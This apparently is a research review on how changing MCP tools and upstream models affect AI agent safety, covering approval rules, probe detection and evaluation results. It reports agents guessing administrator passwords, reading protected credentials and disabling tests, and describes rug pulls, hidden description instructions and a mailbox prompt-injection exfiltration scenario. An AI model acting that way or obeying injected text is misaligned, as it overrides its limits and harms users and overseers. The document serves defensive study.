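Neither Bharti nor Kraishan could observe what MCP servers do. The registry does not store tool definitions, and Kraishan found none in its 72,606 version records. A vendor can therefore rewrite a tool's definition without changing the registry entry. The malicious change to postmark-mcp was even harder to see than a rewritten definition, because it was in the code that sent the email.

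A server's short description in the registry leaves out most of what the server offers, because the publisher has only 100 characters to summarise all its tools. Afsar's *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found 2,766 tools across 195 randomly chosen servers that ran successfully, with a median of eight per server and a maximum of 300. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) examined a different group of servers and found that developers had modified or withdrawn 54.6% of the original tools by the latest version.

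Some publishers state the number of tools in their servers' descriptions, which gives limited evidence of how servers develop. Bharti found 861 such servers. When the stated number changed, it went up in 248 cases and down in 17.

Remote servers can also behave differently while their registry entries stay the same. In October, Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested 1,000 remote servers without logging in and could identify the protocol generation of 626. A month later, they could no longer identify it for 86 of those 626, mostly because they could not reach the server. The registry still listed the same address for 78 of the 86.

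The most direct evidence about live behaviour comes from *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a small study that recorded the responses of 59 tools on 16 MCP servers and repeated the same requests eleven times over 77 days. Seven tools changed their responses, even though every server kept the same version number throughout. The study covered only reputable servers and read-only tools, so the result may not apply to the whole registry.

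None of the seven cases appears to have been an attack. Three involved weather tools, whose answers ought to change. A fourth involved a tool that recommended documentation pages for Amazon's cloud service. Its answers gradually moved away from the original ones and reached the maximum on the researchers' difference score on day 55.

The other three tools changed after Chen and colleagues reinstalled the tools' servers at the same versions. Only the wording of error messages changed, and that wording came from an unpinned library that the servers use to check their input. The researchers had recorded the version of each server but not of its dependencies, so they could not determine which version of the library they had originally used.

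## Can a tool gain power without needing new approval?

Many agents ask a person for approval before using a tool. If the tool changes later, the old approval may cover actions that the person never considered. Whether the agent asks again depends on what its client program stored when the person approved it.

### What a user approves

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves most of the approval process to the client. MCP's *Tools* (2026) recommends that applications show which tools the model can use and let a person refuse a call, but it doesn't prescribe an approval screen. In the code editor VS Code, the user sees the tool's name and the call's input parameters, according to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*. The user can approve just that call or approve later calls too. The user can also approve every tool from an MCP server with a single checkbox.

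When a user permanently approves a tool, the client saves a short record. The code editor Cursor, for example, saves an approval as Mcp(server:tool), according to the bug report *Mcp(...) allowlist entries are written but never matched*. A record like this contains the tool's name but no copy of its description, input schema or code, so the approval covers whatever the server offers under that name.

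The example agent can read without approval. If one of its reading tools became able to send data, the agent could use that ability immediately.

### Rug pulls and honest updates

In a rug pull, a publisher lets users approve a harmless tool and then changes its definition or behaviour. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several forms. The publisher may put hidden instructions in the tool's description, move the server to another address, add a back door without changing the interface, switch to a malicious dependency, or make a series of small changes that each look harmless. The postmark-mcp attack was a rug pull in the server's code.

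An honest update can expose the user in the same way. Suppose the vendor of the issue tracker, at customers' request, adds an optional argument to its search tool that sends the results to any web address. An attacker could then write to the support mailbox and try to get the agent to send internal bug reports to a stranger. The client can detect the new argument but not the vendor's motive, so a useful rule for when to ask the user for approval again has to depend on what the change allows.

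### Compatibility and authority

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows how a tool can gain power without breaking existing calls, using an update to Desktop Commander, an MCP server that runs commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, the server's execute_command tool accepted a command and a time limit, and rejected any other argument. Version 0.1.35 added an argument called shell, which accepts any text and selects the program that interprets the command. If a company had a rule about which commands the agent could run, it had written that rule for one interpreter, and the agent could now choose another.

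Engineers call an update backward compatible if every call that was valid before is still valid. This keeps existing programs from breaking, but it doesn't limit what new calls can do. By contrast, making an optional argument required breaks some old calls but gives the agent no new power.

The difference is clear in symbols. Let [S] be the set of calls that the old input schema accepts, and [S′] the set that the new one accepts. The update is backward compatible if

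[S] ⊆ [S′]

Now let K be the arguments that carry authority, meaning that their values can change the target of an action, where data goes, whose account the tool uses or how the action runs. The set π_K[S] contains every combination of values that these arguments can take in an accepted call. The update is non-amplifying if

π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]

To keep its existing approval, a new version of a tool must not allow any combination of authority-carrying values that the old version did not. Before the Desktop Commander update, the shell argument had to be absent, but afterwards it could also be any text. This makes the update amplifying, although it is still compatible, so the client should ask for approval again.

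The definition compares combinations of arguments because an update can allow a new combination even when each argument, checked alone, looks unchanged. For example, a tool might have required either a file's ID or its path and now require neither. Callers could already omit either one, but now they can also omit both.

K includes every argument by default, so a publisher can't keep a dangerous argument out of it by giving that argument an innocent name. An operator can then mark some arguments, such as a page limit, as harmless. The rule also requires approval when a tool starts to accept undeclared arguments. Otherwise, a publisher could allow undeclared arguments in one release and declare a dangerous one in the next without new approval.

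If every update that skips approval is non-amplifying, a long series of them is non-amplifying too. Ameur and colleagues proved this with a proof checker, assuming the client compares each pair of versions correctly. Small changes to the schema therefore can't add up to a power the user never approved.

The comparison can fail. In a test on 600 artificial schema changes, an earlier version of the rule accepted 27 of the 330 amplifying changes without requiring approval. The corrected version accepted none of those 330, and none of the 333 amplifying changes in a second set. It still required approval for 123 of the 270 harmless changes in the first set.

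### How often do compatible updates widen a tool?

To test the rule on real software, the researchers installed 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and requested the tool list from each release. The servers were a mix of official reference servers and some of the most downloaded third-party ones. The researchers compared successive releases and found 1,197 changes to a tool's input schema, of which 580 were backward compatible. Of the backward-compatible changes, 412 (71%) widened something, and at least 76 (13%) added or widened an argument that carried authority.

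The widened arguments included a web address in the server for the web-scraping service Firecrawl and a target project in a server for the code host GitLab. The figure of 76 is a minimum because the researchers judged only some of the arguments by hand. Two researchers labelled 176 cases separately and agreed on 84% of them, and the third researcher settled the disagreements.

These percentages are not rates for MCP servers in general. An automatic check of argument names flagged 84 authority changes, all in six third-party servers, with 62 of them in just two of those servers. One of the two, which automates mobile phones, added the same two file-path arguments to 37 tools. The sample also left out remote servers, which are six of the ten servers in the example agent.

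### Do clients ask again?

Ameur and colleagues then examined eight clients, developer toolkits and scanners. They built a test server whose file-reading tool changed during a session. The tool lost its restriction to a safe folder and gained an argument for sending data to a web address, but its name and description stayed the same.

Of the eight products studied, six did not ask for new approval when a tool gained power: the official MCP toolkits for TypeScript and Python, Vercel's AI toolkit, VS Code, Claude Code and the scanner mcp-scan. The behaviour of the other two, Claude Desktop and Cursor, could not be determined. The evidence is uneven, because only four of the eight were run, while VS Code was assessed from its source code and the other three from documentation.

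Some products have partial checks. Vercel's toolkit can report that a tool has changed, but developers have to switch this on, and the report doesn't show whether the change widened or narrowed what the tool can do. The scanner compared only a hash of the tool's description, so it missed the test server's change. The scanner's developers later removed that check.

ChatGPT workspaces, which the survey did not cover, have a stronger control. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT keeps a "frozen" copy of the tools and inputs that an administrator approved. On plans with action controls, new tools are off by default, and administrators see changed definitions next to the old ones. But ChatGPT doesn't notify administrators when a tool needs review, so they have to check for themselves.

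Apps published to all ChatGPT users work similarly. In the forum thread *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, the developer jbrodriguez reported that ChatGPT kept using an old tool description after jbrodriguez had changed it. But only the tool's definition is frozen. According to a reply in another thread, *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, tool calls still go to the developer's live server, where the code can change at any time.

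*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, describes the proposed Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, in which publishers sign each version of a tool and users approve any functional change. This lets a client detect changes to a tool's definition, but it can't detect new code if the definition stays the same.

### How many requests can people handle?

A client could request approval again after every change, but people who face too many requests tend to accept them without reading, a problem called approval fatigue. Ameur and colleagues counted how many requests four rules would have produced for existing tools in their sample.

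| When the client asks again | Requests | Compatible widenings accepted silently |
|---|---|---|
| After any change to the definition, including its description | 2,004 | 0 of 412 |
| After any change to the input schema | 1,197 | 0 of 412 |
| When the update is not shown to be non-amplifying | 645 | 0 of 412 |
| When the update is not backward compatible | 617 | 412 of 412 |

All four rules would also require approval for 907 newly added tools. The last two rules produce almost the same number of requests, but for different changes. The compatibility rule mostly requires approval for updates that break old calls, even though many of those updates give the agent no new power, and it misses all 412 compatible widenings. Browsers already use something closer to the non-amplification rule, since they disable an extension when an update adds a permission.

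The non-amplification rule leads to fewer approval requests partly because it ignores descriptions. Of the 2,004 requests under the strictest rule, 807 were for changes to a description or title alone. Most of these changes were probably harmless, but a publisher could add hidden instructions to a description without changing the schema. An operator who uses the non-amplification rule therefore needs a separate check for changed descriptions.

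If the example company's ten servers changed at the average rate in the sample, the company would get about 8 approval requests a month under the non-amplification rule and 24 under the strictest one, plus about 11 for new tools. Real numbers could be higher, because the researchers examined at most 20 releases of each server. One employee could review 8 requests carefully, but if every user had to review them all, users would probably click through most of them without careful thought.

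The proportion of important requests also matters. The 76 confirmed authority changes make up about 12% of the 645 requests under the non-amplification rule and 4% of those under the strictest rule. Nobody has measured how carefully people would read either set, but the researchers expect some "rubber-stamping" even with 645 requests in 21 months.

Software makers are trying to reduce how often they interrupt users for approval. VS Code offers a mode in which a language model reviews each call and refers only the doubtful ones to the user, with a warning that the model can make mistakes. GitLab's *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions*, a plan for its coding agent, proposes saving approvals because asking again in each session causes "unnecessary friction" and brings no security benefit for tools the user already trusts. That argument holds only while the tool stays the same. A saved approval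 would be safer if the client stored it with a hash of the tool's definition and cancelled it when a change to the definition gave the tool more power.

### The same call with a different effect

Even a client that checks every tool definition can allow a call whose meaning has changed. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, tested two versions of GitHub's MCP server. Both accept a repository creation request that specifies only a name, but version 1.3.0 makes the repository public and version 1.4.0 makes it private.

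The upgrade makes the tool safer, but rolling it back is dangerous. Suppose the model reads the definition from version 1.4.0 and tries to create a private repository by leaving out the privacy setting. While the call waits for an employee's approval, an administrator restores version 1.3.0. The employee then approves the call, which contains only a name, and the server creates a public repository even though neither the call nor the approval has changed.

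The same thing can happen during a gradual update, when old and new copies of a server run side by side. In one experiment, incoming calls went at random to two old copies and two new ones. Whenever a call written for the new version reached an old copy, the repository would have been public. The researchers recorded the requests locally, so no real repositories were created or exposed.

They also tested a complete agent with a synthetic tool whose default recipient changed while calls were waiting for permission. All 12 waiting calls went to the new recipient.

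Writing the privacy setting into every call solved the problem for GitHub, because both versions applied it. This doesn't always work. A test version of Microsoft's Azure server added an option to close a resource to the public internet, but that option had no effect in the preceding version.

In other cases, the definition did not show that a tool's behavior had changed. Two releases of DBHub, a database server, had the same relevant definition, but the older one let an agent change data in read-only mode and the newer one blocked such changes. A client that compared the definitions would have treated the releases as identical.

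Kim and Kang propose checking each waiting call against the version that will carry it out. They compared this with simpler policies on six calls written for GitHub's version 1.4.0, which had since been replaced by 1.3.0. Three of the calls included an explicit privacy setting and three did not. Requiring the original version stopped all six. Allowing the replacement for every call completed all six but made three repositories public. Checking each call completed the three with explicit settings and stopped the other three.

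This check requires a reviewed description of what each version does, based on its source code. The researchers wrote descriptions for four servers. These worked without edits on 29 of 32 releases, and the other three needed manual review. An operator could use the method for local servers, but for a remote server, the operator would need the vendor's source code and control over which version answers requests.

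### Testing behaviour with probes

An operator that can't inspect a tool's code can send the tool behavioural probes, which are requests with known answers. Chen and colleagues built ProbeID, which generates up to 512 valid requests from a tool's input schema, including extreme values and different combinations of optional arguments. It sends them while the tool is still trusted and stores the responses, after removing details that change every time, such as timestamps.

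Later, ProbeID repeats a secret selection of the requests and calculates the average difference from the stored responses:

D = (1/m) × Σ d(new response, stored response)

Here m is the number of probes, and d runs from 0 for identical responses to 1 for completely different ones. If D is above a threshold that allows for normal variation, ProbeID refuses the tool. Keeping the selection of probes secret makes it harder for an attacker to answer the probes correctly while changing the tool's other behavior.

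Stored responses can go out of date within a day. In the same researchers' eleven-week study of 59 real tools, seven changed, four of them within 24 hours. The other three changed when the researchers reinstalled those tools' servers at the recorded versions.

Changes outside the tool can also affect probe results. On day 69, a file server began listing an extra folder because someone had renamed a folder on the researchers' computer. A refusal therefore warrants investigation but doesn't prove there was an attack.

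To test how much ProbeID helps an agent, the researchers secretly replaced four servers with altered copies and ran 16 tasks. ProbeID reduced the number of tasks in which the agent received wrong values from 15 to 9, and it refused no calls when the servers were genuine. The benchmark scored every run as a complete success, including those with wrong values, so an operator who tracked only completed tasks would not have noticed the attack.

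### What probes miss

All the remaining wrong values came from two tools. One calculated a property of a matrix the agent had stored earlier. The probes referred to matrices that didn't exist, so the genuine and altered versions of the tool returned the same error. The other tool converted units in batches, and the generator could produce only seven different requests for it, none of which used the altered conversions. Repeating those probes would not have helped.

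Rare changes are also difficult to catch. If a change affects a share φ of possible requests, the chance that at least one of m random probes reaches it is

1 − (1 − φ)^m

If a change affects 5% of requests (φ = 5%), the chance that at least one of 32 probes hits an affected request is about 81%. But one different response may not be enough to cross the threshold. In a separate test, ProbeID missed a change that affected one request in 20 on 14 of 22 local tools, even when it used every stored request. A stricter threshold caught more changes, but one version also refused every legitimate update that changed a tool's answers.

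More probes require more calls. In the agent test, ProbeID made about 126,000 calls. A simpler comparison that counted any difference as a mismatch needed about 8,400 and left wrong values in 8 tasks, compared with 9 for ProbeID. This comparison works best for tools that always give the same answer, and less well for tools such as search, whose results vary.

Probes check only a tool's responses, so they would probably have missed the extra copies that postmark-mcp sent. Probing an email tool also means sending email, unless the vendor provides a test environment. If an attack has already begun when the operator records the first responses, ProbeID will accept the attacker's version as normal.

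## How far do an agent's test results move when its tools change?

A changed tool affects an agent's test results only if it changes what the agent does. Researchers can measure this by rerunning the same tests on the same model with different tools or surrounding software. The most detailed experiment of this kind measures whether agents finish their tasks. Other experiments measure safety, but they usually compare whole frameworks, or an agent with and without tools, rather than two versions of one tool.

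### Task success after tool updates

*MCPEvol-Bench* combines an experiment with a survey of 515 MCP servers across 9,273 versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed 22.1%, which together make up the 54.6% mentioned earlier. In weekly tests of 1,869 remote servers, the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks.

The experiment used 123 servers with 1,272 tools, and 201 tasks written by a language model. The average task offered the agent about 26 tools and needed four or five tool calls. Claude Opus 4.5 then acted as the servers' developers. In each round it chose one of 11 kinds of change, such as adding a tool or rewriting a description, and edited the server's code while trying to keep the original functions working. Twelve models attempted the tasks with the original servers, again after three rounds of changes, and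 again after five. Another model graded each attempt from 1 to 10 on how well it fulfilled the task.

| Model | Original servers | After five rounds | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.93 | +2.3% |

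The percentages are relative, so GPT-5.4's 13.7% drop is a loss of about one point on the ten-point scale. Nine of the 12 models scored lower after five rounds. Llama 3.3 was already failing most tasks, so its stable score doesn't show that it adapted well. GPT-5.4 was narrowly ahead with the original tools, but Claude Opus 4.6 was clearly ahead after the changes.

Adding a tool lowered scores by an average of 0.96 points, adding one while rewriting related descriptions by 0.90, and rewriting a tool's description alone by 0.81. Removing a tool lowered scores by only 0.13 points, and removing parameters made almost no difference. These estimates are rough because the researchers divided the effect evenly when a server had gone through several kinds of change. Still, the result for descriptions is another reason to check them separately from input schemas.

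The agents rarely had trouble writing a valid call, but their planning and reasoning errors each rose by about 35%. In one case, the update added optional minimum and maximum prices to a tool that finds train tickets. The old call would still have worked, but GPT-5.4 set both prices to zero and found no trains, and its score fell from 10 to 4. In another case, a reworded description led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to request a web address that didn't work. The model then published a page of mostly old research papers for a user who had asked for the latest ones.

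A model wrote these changes, so real updates may have different effects. The researchers partly addressed this by running 86 tasks on 50 real historical server versions. Three leading models scored 4–12% lower on the old versions than on the current ones. This supports the finding that changing versions matters, although the test moved to older versions and real updates move to newer ones. The researchers had also screened the tasks by running them on the original servers, which probably favoured those servers. They left out servers that need a key from an outside provider, which would exclude many of the services a company uses.

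The benchmark's main limitation for safety evaluation is that it measures task success. An agent that can't find a train is unhelpful but not dangerous, and one that carries out a harmful request perfectly would score highly. The 13.7% drop therefore can't be converted into a change in the agent's rate of harmful behaviour.

### Safety results with the model held fixed

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) compares how eight open-weight models respond to the same harmful requests with and without tools. The requests came from AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs each harmful task with the tools needed to carry it out. The table shows how often three of the models refused.

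| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, no tools | 94.1% | 96.8% | 93.5% |
| Instructions for an agent, no tools | 96.3% | 96.9% | 94.0% |
| Tools visible, but told to answer in words | 39.5% | 73.0% | 85.0% |
| Told to use the tools | 9.6% | 29.5% | 78.0% |

Making the tools visible lowered refusal rates in all eight models, by 8.5 to 54.5 percentage points, even though the models had instructions to answer in words. Telling the models to use the tools brought the total drop to between 15.5 and 84.4 points. The scoring method may account for part of the difference, because a language model judged the answers given without tools, while the researchers counted harmful tool calls in the other conditions. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports the same pattern on three benchmarks for models that also process images.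 Repeating the original request just before the final answer restored some of the refusals.

Changing the whole framework can have an equally large effect. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, put four GPT models into five frameworks for scientific work and sent each combination 50 harmful chemistry requests. GPT-5.2 on its own gave a harmful answer to 2% of them in at least one of three attempts. The figure stayed at 2% in one framework and rose to 4%, 20%, 24% and 72% in the others. GPT-6 Luna, the newest model tested, was no worse in any framework than on its own when the requests were direct. With an automated attack that kept rewording each request, its rate rose from 2% alone to between 8% and 30% in the frameworks.

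With only 50 requests, a single request shifts the result by two percentage points, but a rise from 2% to 72% is far too large to be chance. Lee and colleagues could not tell which part of a framework caused the changes. They recommend repeating safety tests whenever the model, the instructions, the tools or the logic that connects them changes.

It would be convenient if some frameworks were simply safer than others, but Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHazard*, found no such order. Their benchmark has 2,653 tasks in which every step looks reasonable but the steps together do harm. Six models ran in both Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, with these attack success rates:

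| Model | OpenClaw | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 71.1% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 64.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 24.1% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 63.0% | 65.6% |
| GLM-4.6 | 70.8% | 82.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.0% | 78.3% |

The paper's text describes attacks as consistently more successful in OpenClaw, but its figures show this for only three of the six models. If a company moved from Kimi K2 to Kimi K2.5, the framework that had been safer would become the more dangerous one.

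*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared direct questions with three ways of organising a model's work, using six models and 60,112 scored answers. The hypotheses and main analysis were registered in advance. Letting the model reason in steps with simple tools and having a second copy of the model criticise the answer each changed the average safety score by only 0.8 percentage points. Splitting each question into parts for separate calls lowered the score by 7.3 points, partly because most of those calls never received the multiple-choice options. The effects also varied by model. On questions that tested whether a model tells users what they want to hear, splitting lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points.

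These results are compatible with the larger effects above. Gringras used questions about bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal, most of them with multiple-choice answers. The available tools were a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, none of which could do much harm, and the step-by-step agents used a tool in only about 24% of runs. Adding software around a model may therefore matter less than giving it tools that can carry out a harmful request.

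Small samples can also hide an effect. In *Enmo Safety* (2026), a protective framework cut the success rate of hidden-instruction attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 8.0% to zero. But with 25 test items per benchmark, none of the study's differences was statistically significant at the level of individual items.

None of these experiments repeats a safety test after updating one tool from one released version to the next and leaving the rest of the agent unchanged. That would be the most useful measurement for an operator deciding whether last week's update matters.

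### Why safe parts can make an unsafe agent

Testing each changed tool by itself would take less work than testing the whole agent, but the result can be misleading. Suppose an evaluator tests a tool that reads private mail in an agent that can't send anything out. An attacker's email may confuse the model, but the mail stays inside the company. The evaluator then tests a tool that posts text to any web address in an agent with no private data, so the model may post something silly but can't reveal any secrets. Both tools pass, but if the example agent has both, an attacker can write to the support mailbox and ask the agent to post other customers' emails to a website.

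Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns this into a short proof. Start with the set of abilities an agent has, A. Add every ability that a rule allows, such as "reading mail and posting to the web together make it possible to leak mail", and repeat until nothing new appears. The result is the closure, cl(A). If F is the set of forbidden abilities, the agent is safe when

cl(A) ∩ F = ∅

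Two safe sets can have an unsafe union. In the example, cl({read mail}) contains only reading mail and cl({post}) contains only posting, so neither includes the forbidden ability, but cl({read mail, post}) does.

Spera, who works for a company with a provisional patent on the method, acknowledges that security researchers have known the basic problem for decades. The formal version is useful because a computer can calculate the closure quickly, even for a large set of tools, so an evaluator can check all ten servers together instead of trying every pair. But the check is only as good as its list of rules, and a vendor's update can make a new rule true without anyone adding it to the list.

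Dividing a harmful task into pieces can similarly prevent a model from judging it correctly. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, cite an experiment in which models refused 88–96% of complete harmful tasks. When the researchers split the tasks into harmless-looking pieces and sent them in separate sessions, the models refused only 5.5–16.6%. An agent that passes work between several model calls could accidentally split a task in the same way.

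### Is it safe to remove a tool?

The same mathematics seems to offer operators a shortcut. Let S(T) be all the action sequences that are possible with a set of tools T, and let H be the harmful ones. If an evaluator has shown that S(T) contains nothing in H, removing a tool can't change that. The smaller set T′ allows only sequences that T already allowed:

T′ ⊆ T implies S(T′) ⊆ S(T)

Adding a tool makes new sequences of tool calls possible, and the old claim doesn't cover them. By this argument, an operator would need to retest after adding a tool but not after removing one.

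The argument is valid for claims about what is possible, provided the remaining tools work as before. Most safety evaluations, however, measure what a model tends to do. The failure rate is the total probability of the harmful sequences:

q(T) = Σ P(s | T), for every s in S(T) ∩ H

Removing a tool can eliminate some harmful sequences, but it can also make the model more likely to choose the ones that remain. The rate of harm is certain to stay the same after the removal only if it was zero because no harmful sequences existed.

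In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents repair tasks with obstacles, such as a folder the agent had no permission to change, and recorded 19,371 runs with eight models. Some agents that already had enough evidence that they needed help went on to guess administrator passwords, read protected credentials or disable tests. These unsafe requests occurred in 3.89% of runs without a tool for asking a person for help, and in 0.68% with one. Removing the tool could therefore make unsafe requests nearly six times as common. The researchers added instructions along with the tool, so the tool may not account for the whole difference, and one model rarely used it.

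Two other studies also found that agents' test results changed with their tools. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused the harmful AgentHarm tasks as plain tool-using agents, but refused more than 90% of them when given a refusal tool and a step for thinking about safety. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) gave coding agents narrow tools, such as one that can edit a single function but can't overwrite the whole file, and found that these tools reduced unwanted changes. Written guidelines without the tools made several kinds of misbehaviour worse. Removing a narrow tool could leave an agent with only a broader, riskier one.

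Tools can also disappear without the operator removing them. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes an agent that scans a file before uploading it. If the scanning service goes down, the agent may find another scanner or upload the file unscanned, and either choice completes the user's task. Such outages are a realistic concern, since many remote servers stopped working during the *MCPEvol-Bench* survey.

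The agent could upload a file without scanning it even while the scanner worked, so it was never true that no harmful sequence existed. The earlier tests showed only that the model usually scanned files first. If the upload tool itself rejected unscanned files, losing the scanner would stop the upload. An operator can reasonably skip a retest after removing a tool if code blocks the harmful action, but not if safety depends on the model's behavior.

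### Testing the surrounding system

Neumann and Singh call the combined effect of interacting components a cascade, and argue that evaluators should examine it directly. In their invented example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. One component adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and the model responds accordingly. The company ends up with a formal report about a moment of ordinary stress. Testing the model alone would miss the problem, because the model responded sensibly to its input, while testing the finished chatbot would reveal the bad outcome but not which component to fix.

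They propose system-wide audits in addition to model tests, but their paper contains no experiment. The measurements above support their main point, since the same model can be much safer in one framework than in another. *ClawSafety* (2026), a benchmark of 120 attacks on personal agents, also concludes that safety is a property of the whole deployed system.

The main objection is the amount of testing required. If each of the example agent's ten servers has an old and a new version, there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations. Testing every combination against the 328 attacks from *AgentS4D* would take 335,872 runs. The company needs to test only the combination it uses, but each update creates a new one.

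Proof is even further out of reach for an evaluator who can only observe the agent's choices. Franco and Gershenson consider a simplified agent that remembers L items, each with B + 1 possible values. To be certain that any such agent is safe, an evaluator may have to examine

(B + 1)^L + L − 1

different situations. With ten items and ten possible values for each, that is about ten billion. This is the worst case for absolute certainty, and estimating a failure rate from a sample takes far fewer runs.

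Evaluators can use fewer resources by running the same cases before and after an update and counting how many results changed in each direction. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating the cases on the model without its tools, which helps show whether a problem comes from the model or from the software around it. Because models don't always give the same answer, evaluators also need to run each case several times to separate the effect of the update from chance.

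Comparing an agent's test results before and after a tool change requires an old configuration that still works. *MCPEvol-Bench* downloaded 1,461 server projects from npm but kept only the 515 that would run. It simulated updates because so many historical versions had broken dependencies. Scoring can also be hard to reproduce. Gringras calculated that using keywords instead of a language model to detect refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. The model was also hard to hold fixed. Gringras had to discard 2,000 answers meant to come from Gemini 3 Pro because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced them.

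## What happens to a safety evaluation when the upstream model changes?

Gringras noticed that an older Gemini model had answered 2,000 of the questions, but an operator who isn't running an experiment could easily miss a substitution like that. A different model may follow a hidden instruction that the old one ignored, even if every package and tool stays the same. The way the change happens determines how much warning the operator gets and whether the old model stays available.

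### Four kinds of model change

| Change | What the operator can see | Does requesting a dated version prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider announces a new version | A new name and release notes | Yes, until the provider retires the old version |
| The provider changes what runs behind the same name | Often nothing | Only in part |
| The provider retires a version | A notice, an error message or an automatic switch to another model | No |
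| Someone fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a downloaded model | A different file hash | Not applicable, but the operator can keep the original file |

Hosted models often have two kinds of name. An alias, such as gpt-5, points to whichever version the provider currently assigns to it, while a dated name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, refers to one specific version. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found that DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat had pointed to ten documented releases over 19 months. An agent that requested deepseek-chat throughout that period would have changed models repeatedly without any change to its own settings.

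A dated name prevents that kind of switch, but the provider can still change the system that runs the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that providers may replace software or hardware, or adjust the model itself to resist new attacks. Bugs can also change the model's output. Anthropic reported in 2025 that three bugs had affected Claude Sonnet 4 while its interface stayed the same (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, *Test Before You Deploy*, 2026). Routing errors affected up to 16% of requests, and another bug put stray characters into the output.

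Everyone who uses a hosted model eventually has to switch versions because providers retire old ones. *AI Assurance* (2026) puts the usual life of a version at 12 to 18 months after general release. The retirement date also depends on the host. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's hosting service, Bedrock, listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. One of Cohere's models stayed on Bedrock for about 11 months after Cohere retired it.

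An operator can gain some time by switching hosts, but the same model may behave differently on the new host. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, adds content filters to OpenAI's models by default. Hosts may also run a model at lower numerical precision to save money. Only one of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined disclosed the precision for each model. Groq, another host, automatically sends requests for some retired models to newer ones, so the agent keeps working and the operator may not notice the replacement.

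### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change in behaviour, or in the surrounding system, that the provider has not publicly linked to a named version and a date. A new safety filter or routing rule qualifies even if the model's weights stay the same. They score what nine model providers and seven hosts publish. They do not count silent updates, because outsiders can't see most of them.

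| Practice | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Put a version or date in model names | 9 |
| Document a version that users can pin | 5 |
| Describe changes in the behaviour of existing models | 3 or 4 (the paper gives both figures) |
| List the version that each alias currently leads to | 2 |
| Mention safety-related changes in release notes | 2 |
| Name the exact version tested in a safety report | 1 |
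| Let outsiders confirm that the model in service is the one tested | 0 |

One person scored the providers, and a co-author checked the evidence. Providers averaged 16.4 of 37 possible points, with scores ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

Providers scored low because their safety results are hard to match to a model, not because they skip safety testing. Seven of the nine publish numerical safety results. OpenAI's 40-page safety report on GPT-5 covers "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but doesn't link either to a dated version that a customer can request. Anthropic came closest to making this link, because its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the tests used the final released version. But some of its dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

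Replicate, a model host, provides a stronger link between an evaluation and the model it tested. It identifies each deployed model by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can record the hash and request the same model later. The operator still has to trust Replicate to run the model that matches the hash.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for disclosure:

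- **Capability.** If a change moves test scores or refusal rates past a set threshold, or gives the model a new dangerous ability, the provider repeats the full evaluation.
- **Drift.** If the model's responses to a large, fixed set of prompts shift past a threshold, the provider updates its documentation.
- **Components.** If the provider changes a system prompt, filter, routing rule or similar part, it publishes a record of the change within a fixed period.

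The component trigger would probably help the example company most, because it would show when to repeat the agent's tests even if the model's name had not changed. The paper's thresholds are only illustrations, and providers could tune their models to the fixed prompts. Six of the nine providers have terms that restrict or could discourage benchmarking, so the researchers recommend legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith.

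### Changes in deployed models

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran directly as code fell from 52% to 10%. A correct program with extra text around it would fail this test, so the drop doesn't prove that GPT-4 had become worse at programming, but the change would still have broken any software that ran the answers automatically.

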